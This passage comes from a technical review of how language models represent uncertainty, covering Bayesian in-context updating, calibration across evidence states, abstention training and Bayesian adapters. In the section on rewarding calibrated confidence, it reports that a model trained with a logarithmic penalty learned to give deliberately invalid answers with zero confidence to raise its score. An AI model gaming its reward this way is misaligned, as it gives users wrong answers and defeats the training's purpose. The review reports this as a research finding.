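| 256 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The predictions are close to Bayesian with many examples. The errors are mostly larger with few examples, when correct uncertainty matters most. With four examples of the four-symbol source, the models also gave about 15% of their probability to text that was not one of the symbols, which the table does not show.

Errors are larger when the examples come in a single order, as they normally do in a user's prompt. For the 7B model and 256 coin tosses, the divergence for a single order was 0.020 bits, equivalent to giving heads a probability of 58% when the correct figure is 50%. The average error in this test was smaller, about 4 percentage points.

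Chlon and colleagues also tested the width of predictions, using number pairs that follow a noisy straight line. A Bayesian prediction for a new point includes uncertainty about the line, so it is wider when there are few pairs or when the new point lies far from them. An ordinary least-squares fit with a fixed noise level ignores that uncertainty. With four pairs, the 7B model's prediction was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the least-squares one in 95% of cases. The variance of the model's predictions also rose and fell with the Bayesian variance from one question to the next, with a correlation of 0.57 for four pairs and 0.74 for sixteen. This second result matters because a model that was vague about everything might also do well in the first comparison. It is evidence that the model widens its predictions for roughly the right reasons, though less accurately when it has few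 examples.

Predictions depend on the order of the examples largely because of positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position in the text. When Chlon and colleagues restarted Qwen2.5-7B's position numbers at each example, the variance due to order fell by a factor of about 21. The same change made predictions much worse on a task where the first example had a special role. The order of coin tosses did not affect the predictions of small transformers they trained without positional encoding.

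This reply does not fully answer the objection from the drug trial. Chlon and colleagues mainly score predictions based on real examples, but the company needs the model's predictions to stay coherent as the model adds examples of its own.

### The amount of updating

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) examined how models' predictions change with each coin toss they are shown. Before seeing any tosses, every model tested leaned towards heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt described. Three example tosses brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, but they still did not fully match it after 100.

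In one test, the coin's probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 tosses. The models adapted faster than the standard Bayesian calculation, which counts all tosses equally. Some models were fitted almost perfectly by a calculation that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new toss. This discounting limits how certain a model can become about the coin. With γ = 0.95, the counts level off at a total of 20, so further tosses stop reducing the uncertainty about the probability of heads. Discounting could also explain why uncertainty shrank too slowly in two of the models that Falck and colleagues tested. Discounting old tosses is a mistake if the coin never changes, but it was sensible in this test because the coin did change.

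*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins with a fixed bias. Over 100 tosses, the models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. This resembles the results from removing facts, where models often pass the directional test but fail the calibrated one. Smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when the tosses arrived one per turn instead of in a single prompt.

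In a second task, the models had to infer a user's taste from film ratings and then predict a new rating. Larger models identified the type of user more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve. A model can apparently infer the type of user, which is the first step of Bayesian averaging, without properly using that inference to predict the rating, which is the second.

### Models trained to update

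Some researchers train transformers specifically to make Bayesian predictions. They draw a rule from a known prior, use the rule to generate a sequence, train the network to predict each item from the ones before it, and repeat with new rules. The training loss is lowest when the network outputs the Bayesian prediction, for the same reason that *Knockout* learns to average over a missing input. TabPFN, which did well at filling in survey answers, is one of these networks.

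Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, checked whether such networks also have the right posterior. They had a network continue a sequence many times and treated the share of heads in each completed sequence as one draw from its posterior, much as in the third statistic above. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the draws closely matched the correct distribution. With an empty prompt, they matched the prior used in training. In a regression task, when the examples came from a rule unlike those in training, the draws matched neither of the two posteriors the researchers had calculated. The researchers could not tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch. They also do not know whether the method works for ordinary language models.

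*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) applies this kind of training to text. The network was trained only on artificial sequences, yet its predictions of Wikipedia articles in six languages improved as the preceding text grew longer. This shows that the network learned from context on real data, but not whether its uncertainty about the language was right.

Training can also teach a model when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments. Shuffling earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment with independent trials, but it did change them in one where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer.

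*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked a model to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. The average probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers then trained the model to give, from the start, the probabilities it would otherwise reach later. This greatly reduced the drift, but its effect on calibration was mixed. On one science benchmark, the expected calibration error was 0.125 for the original model asked directly. The trained model's error was 0.085 when the prompt included five answers sampled beforehand, and 0.194 when it included only one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coherence does not guarantee calibration, since a model's probabilities can be stable but wrong.

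*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the test to beliefs a model revises while reasoning. It measures whether the starting belief predicts the change in belief. For example, a model that tends to move from 70% to 80% and from 30% to 20% is reinforcing its first impression. A correct reasoner should score zero, but a nonzero score does not prove that the updating is at fault, because a badly calibrated starting belief can also make the changes predictable.

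### Separating too few examples from noise

A model may be unsure because it has seen too few examples or because the outcome is noisy. The standard split of entropy separates the two, but it requires averaging over θ, and a language model gives no direct access to its θ, if it has one. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, avoid this problem by adding invented examples to the prompt. They choose some extra inputs Z, let the model generate answers U to them, and measure how uncertain it remains about the real question:

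V = E[H(y | x, U, Z, D)],

where D is the set of real examples, x is the new input and the average runs over the generated answers. For a coherent Bayesian model, V is never smaller than the part of the uncertainty due to noise, because the invented answers stand in for some of the missing knowledge of θ but usually not all of it. The researchers search for the inputs that make V smallest. Subtracting V from the total entropy then gives a minimum for the part due to too few examples.

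For a coin that has landed heads twice and tails once, the predicted probability of heads is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. One imagined toss changes the prediction to 0.667 if it lands heads or 0.5 if it lands tails. The average entropy falls to 0.951 bits, so the method estimates that at least 0.020 bits come from the lack of examples. The true figure is 0.129 bits, and with 100 imagined tosses the estimate would come within about 0.007 bits of it.

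The guarantee depends on coherence, which language models often lack. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore average the predictions over shuffled orders of the examples and accept only invented inputs that leave the average prediction nearly unchanged, as the martingale property requires. These steps make the model's predictions more coherent but do not guarantee that they come from a true posterior.

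On artificial data, the method behaved much like a Bayesian model. In a task with two crescent-shaped groups of points, the part of the uncertainty due to noise was large along the boundary between the groups, and the other part was large where there were few examples. On real text datasets, the estimates also helped detect unfamiliar inputs and decide which options to explore.

The method does not detect facts missing from the question itself. If a blood test is lost, for example, the method counts the resulting uncertainty as noise, as the standard split of entropy does.

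## Training models to match confidence to the evidence

In the newborn's case, an untrained model was 96% confident that it could diagnose the boy from his history, but only one in five of its diagnoses was right. Li and colleagues tried to correct such errors by training models on many versions of each question that showed different facts. Their goal, which they call evidence-state calibration, is for confidence to equal the success rate on average and to change by as much as the success rate does when the evidence changes.

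### Why calibration alone is not enough

Suppose a question has two evidence states, and a model answers correctly 20% of the time from one and 80% of the time from the other. If its confidence is 0.5 in both, it is calibrated over the two states together, because its success rate averages 0.5. But its confidence differs from its success rate by 0.3 in each state, for a mean squared error of 0.09.

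Li and colleagues prove that the squared error always splits into two parts. Problem i has mᵢ evidence states, c is the confidence, p* is the success rate, and a bar marks an average over the problem's states. Let δₛₜ = (cₜ − cₛ) − (p*ₜ − p*ₛ), the gap between the change in confidence and the change in success from state s to state t. Then

E[(c − p*)²] = Eᵢ[(c̄ᵢ − p̄*ᵢ)²] + Eᵢ[Σ δₛₜ² / (2mᵢ²)],

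where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of states, and Eᵢ averages over problems, weighted by their number of states. The first term is the error in a problem's average confidence, and the second is the error in how confidence changes between its states.

In the example, the average confidence is right, so the first term is zero. The gap δ is −0.6 in one direction and 0.6 in the other, so the second term is (0.36 + 0.36)/8 = 0.09, which is the whole error. Confidences of 0.4 and 1.0 would match the change in success exactly but be 0.2 too high in both states, so the whole error of 0.04 would come from the first term.

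Even a perfect reasoner could not meet the condition on changes for every patient. Without the blood test from the second section, a doctor who always answers "no disease" is right for 61% of patients and should be 61% confident each time. But for any one patient the answer is either right or wrong, so the success rate is 1 or 0, and the doctor cannot know which. The expected squared error is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.24, even though the doctor reasoned correctly. Like the guarantee about entropy, the condition is reasonable only as an average over similar cases.

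### How the training works

The method, called SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), starts by building the evidence states. Li and colleagues divided medical cases into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests, then combined the history with different subsets of the rest. For cases from MIMIC, a collection of real hospital records, the model had to choose among four abdominal diseases. For cases from MedQA, it had to name the diagnosis without a list of options.

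A third dataset, MuSiQue, contains encyclopedia questions that depend on three paragraphs. In every version except one with no paragraphs, related but unhelpful paragraphs replaced any that were missing, which kept the total at three. The model therefore could not tell what was missing by counting paragraphs.

The model then answered ten times from each state at a temperature of 1, and the share of correct answers, p̂, served as an estimate of its success rate. Training did not change the model that gave these answers. It changed a separate copy, which saw the same question and evidence but had to reply with a single letter: A to answer now, or S to seek more information. If ℓ_A and ℓ_S are the copy's scores for the two letters, its confidence is

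c = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_S)).

Training adjusts the copy to reduce the cross-entropy

L = −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c).

For the newborn's history, p̂ was 0.2 and the untrained confidence was 0.96, which gives a loss of 2.58. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the confidence is 0.2. A success rate estimated from ten answers is noisy but right on average, so the noise does not bias confidence in either direction. Li and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error is at most half the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum, so reducing the loss limits both parts of the error.

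### How much it helped

The researchers tested three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between confidence and success rate, so lower is better. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and higher is better. Platt scaling corrects the untrained confidence by rescaling it with two fitted numbers.

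| Model | Dataset | Brier, untrained | Brier, Platt scaling | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | MIMIC | 0.219 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MedQA | 0.223 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MuSiQue | 0.184 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MedQA | 0.143 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 |
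| Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MIMIC | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.689 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MedQA | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MuSiQue | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.752 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MIMIC | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.761 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MedQA | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MuSiQue | 0.122 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.779 | 0.818 |

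SuffiCE had the best scores in every row, but in eleven of the twelve rows Platt scaling alone achieved more than half of SuffiCE's improvement in the Brier score. Much of the original error was therefore in the overall level of confidence. Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't change AUROC. The gains in AUROC, such as Kimi K2.6's rise from 0.686 to 0.844 on MIMIC, are better evidence that training taught the models something about the individual cases.

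The untrained models' scores also depend on how the researchers measured confidence. When they asked Kimi K2.6 to state a probability instead of choosing a letter, its Brier score on MIMIC was 0.131 rather than 0.219. By the letter measure, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B were underconfident on all three datasets, and Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three. But a model that expects to be right 80% of the time may still have good reason to ask for another test, so preferring S is not necessarily an error.

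The condition on changes is measured by the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success as evidence is added. This correlation was between 0.25 and 0.45 for the untrained models and between 0.39 and 0.72 after training. After training, the change in confidence still differed from the change in success by 18 to 29 percentage points on average, depending on the model and dataset. Some of that gap is unavoidable, as the example of the doctor shows, but Li and colleagues estimate only the part due to sampling ten answers, and that part is small.

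They also trained Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete evidence only. On MIMIC, its Brier score on the mixed evidence states was 0.130, slightly worse than with no training. On MedQA and MuSiQue it was 0.131 and 0.101, about the same as with Platt scaling. The correlation for changes still rose from 0.37 to 0.55 on MedQA, so learning which cases are hard apparently helps somewhat with missing evidence too.

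Li and colleagues conclude that the rest of the gain comes from training across evidence states. However, some of SuffiCE's advantage may come from more varied examples, because it was trained on four to eight versions of each problem, while the complete-evidence version was trained repeatedly on the same files. A comparison with a version trained on several times as many complete files would separate the two explanations.

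### The same amount of evidence with different facts

One MuSiQue question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion chose as arbitrator. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, the second the convert as Ali, and the third the arbitrator as Abu Musa Ashaari. On questions of this kind, a model given only the first two paragraphs was right 6% of the time. Its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 afterwards.

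The researchers then compared all the states that contained two of the three useful paragraphs. Without training, the model's confidence was similar in each state, so it responded to how much useful evidence there was. With training, its confidence was low when the final paragraph was missing and higher when it was present, in line with the success rate.

Li and colleagues suggest that the trained model judges whether the chain of reasoning is complete. But its confidence also rose when it had the final paragraph and an earlier one was missing. This rise was justified, since the model often answered correctly in those cases, but it means a simpler strategy could explain the result. A question that asks for a person's name is easier to answer if some paragraph contains a plausible name, and the model may have learned to look for one.

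Complete evidence did not always produce high confidence either. Another question was when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. Even with all three paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly only 30% of the time. Training lowered its confidence from 0.96 to 0.34. A label of "sufficient" or "insufficient" would have missed this, because the paragraphs contained all the facts and the model still usually failed.

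In the newborn's case, training lowered the confidence based on the history from 0.96 to 0.50, while the confidence with the biopsy was 0.97. A doctor using the 95% threshold from the first section would now order the biopsy. The error is still large, since the success rate from the history was 0.20. Confidence was 47 points lower with the history than with the biopsy, while accuracy was 80 points lower.

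### New datasets

To see whether the training carries over, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one medical dataset and tested it on the other.

| Training and test data | Brier, untrained | Brier, trained on the other dataset | Brier, trained on the same dataset | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, then MedQA | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 | 0.746 | 0.779 |
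| MedQA, then MIMIC | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 | 0.689 | 0.746 |

Training on either dataset improved the ranking of cases on the other, but not calibration. Qwen3.5-9B succeeds in 81% of the MIMIC test states and 50% of the MedQA ones, and after training its confidence stayed near the level it learned from its training dataset. The confidence of a model trained on MedQA was therefore too low on MIMIC, and its Brier score was worse than without training. A hospital that adopted such a model would need to recalibrate it on its own patients.

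The researchers acknowledge that they prepared the evidence states in advance instead of letting a model gather evidence in a conversation, estimated each success rate from only ten answers, and did not test the method in real clinical use. The test sets were also small, with 60 to 80 problems each. All the models answered without reasoning at length first, so the results do not show whether the training would correct a reasoning model that invents a missing fact partway through.

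### Training models to abstain

Most other remedies use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If only right answers earn points, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that ordinary training of this kind could reduce refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When unanswerable maths problems made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

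*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also trained a model to say what is missing. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also correctly explains why the question has no answer. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly named the problem in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Wrongful refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%.

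When the scoring did not penalize refusing answerable questions, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable ones but also 36.2% of the answerable ones. Part of the improvement required no training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original model refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions, though it answered fewer of the answerable ones correctly than the trained model did.

This training teaches a model to recognize whether a question is answerable, not to compare its confidence with a threshold. If the model recognizes a question as answerable but has only a 5% chance of getting it right, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" loses a whole point, so the model should guess. Liang and colleagues tested the model on answerable and unanswerable questions but did not vary the amount of information in partly informative inputs, so the results provide little evidence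 on whether its doubt grows as more information is missing.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and scored the two together:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing its likeliest answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

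Other proper scoring rules can fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right scores −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. In a small prediction game where right answers were unlikely, a model trained with this penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Training with the same penalty on ordinary questions did not cause this behavior.

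Damani and colleagues did train and test with varying amounts of evidence. They took questions that depend on two paragraphs and removed neither, one or both, keeping the total at eight paragraphs. The table compares this mixture with a test set that always included both paragraphs.

| Training | Accuracy, complete evidence | Calibration error, complete evidence | Accuracy, mixed evidence | Calibration error, mixed evidence |
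|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 46.0% | 0.54 |
| Reward for calibrated confidence as well | 62.1% | 0.03 | 44.4% | 0.08 |

The model in the first row stated confidence above 90% almost every time, and its calibration errors are exactly those of a model that always states 100%. Its confidence therefore hardly changed when paragraphs were missing. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the calibration error, so with the calibration reward, average confidence must have fallen by between 7 and 29 points. Accuracy fell by about 18 points, so this result is compatible with the calibrated reading.

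It does not test the condition on changes, because each question appeared with only one version of its evidence. The comparison is between groups of questions, so a model could do well on average while responding to the wrong paragraphs. On six other datasets, the average calibration error was 0.21 with the calibration reward and 0.46 without it. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that 0.21 is still high.

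They also tried giving half a point for abstaining. When told to answer every question, the model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.31 on complete evidence. They explain that such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right exceeds 50%, not what the chance is.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out another weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If it states 95% in every attempt at a question, the training cannot reward 30%. SuffiCE avoids this problem because its loss compares the model's probability directly with the target. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as its answer.

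### Bayesian adapters

Bayesian deep learning offers a different kind of remedy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) retrains a large model with less computation. It keeps each large weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Bayesian versions keep a probability distribution over these small tables. BLoB, a method described in *C-LoRA* (2025), gives each entry of A a mean and a variance and keeps B as a single fitted table. The model makes several predictions, each with a different random draw of A, and averages them. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses ten draws for such methods. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both tables random and uses the spread of the draws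 to represent epistemic uncertainty.

This is uncertainty about the parameters in the small added tables only, because the original weights stay fixed. The spread can therefore be zero even when a blood test is missing, as can disagreement within an ensemble. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the size of the random variation depend on the input. Such a model might learn to vary more when evidence is missing, but it would probably need to train on incomplete inputs.

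According to *TokUR* (2025), researchers had tested Bayesian language models mainly on simple single-choice and multiple-choice problems, comparing confidence with accuracy. Such tests can reveal overconfidence but do not show how confidence changes when part of a question is removed. No published test of these adapters seems to compare confidence on the same questions with and without their evidence.

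### Whether trained confidence is Bayesian

A model can pass these tests without averaging over the missing information. In the blood-test example, a model trained with SuffiCE could learn from past successes and failures alone to report 0.61 for patients without the test. It would not need to represent the 40% chance of a positive result or the probability of disease after each result.

The difference matters when conditions change. In the second hospital, where only 5% of these patients test positive, the doctor would be right about 91% of the time without the test. A system that averages explicitly could calculate this by replacing 40% with 5%, but one that learned only the success rate would need new examples. The transfer results fit this pattern, since the trained models carried over some knowledge of which cases were easier, but their confidence still reflected the old success rate.

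SuffiCE also doesn't change the model's answers, only the separate confidence signal. The model that diagnoses the newborn gives the same mixture of right and wrong diagnoses as before, with the same response entropy. The confidence signal can even come from a different model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without showing it any of Kimi K2.6's answers, and its Brier scores were at least as good as those of Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own success rates. The confidence can therefore be a learned forecast of another system's performance, made without access to that system's beliefs.

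Researchers cannot use this signal to check the martingale property either. A coherent reasoner's probability of disease is 0.39 before the blood test and averages 0.39 afterwards. But the chance that the reasoner's best answer is right can rise on average, here from 0.61 to 0.93. SuffiCE reports only that chance, so researchers would need the model's probability for each diagnosis to check coherence.

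Some researchers train language models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a task by Qiu and colleagues in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each round, the program uses the user's choice to update its probabilities for what the user prefers. Qiu and colleagues trained language models on examples from this program, and *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) reports that the models' updating improved in the flight task and a shopping task. The amount of evidence varies in this work because each round adds some, but the evidence concerns the user's preferences, not a missing part of a single question.

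Better predictions in such tasks do not reveal how a model produces them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* notes that agreement with Bayesian predictions does not show that training itself updates the network's weights by Bayes' rule. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a Bayesian program in games such as guessing a hidden word. One version learns only the program's questions and guesses, while another also learns to write down the program's current probabilities before it acts. The second version exposes more of the process, because researchers could compare the written probabilities with the exact ones after each clue and check whether the model's next question follows from them.
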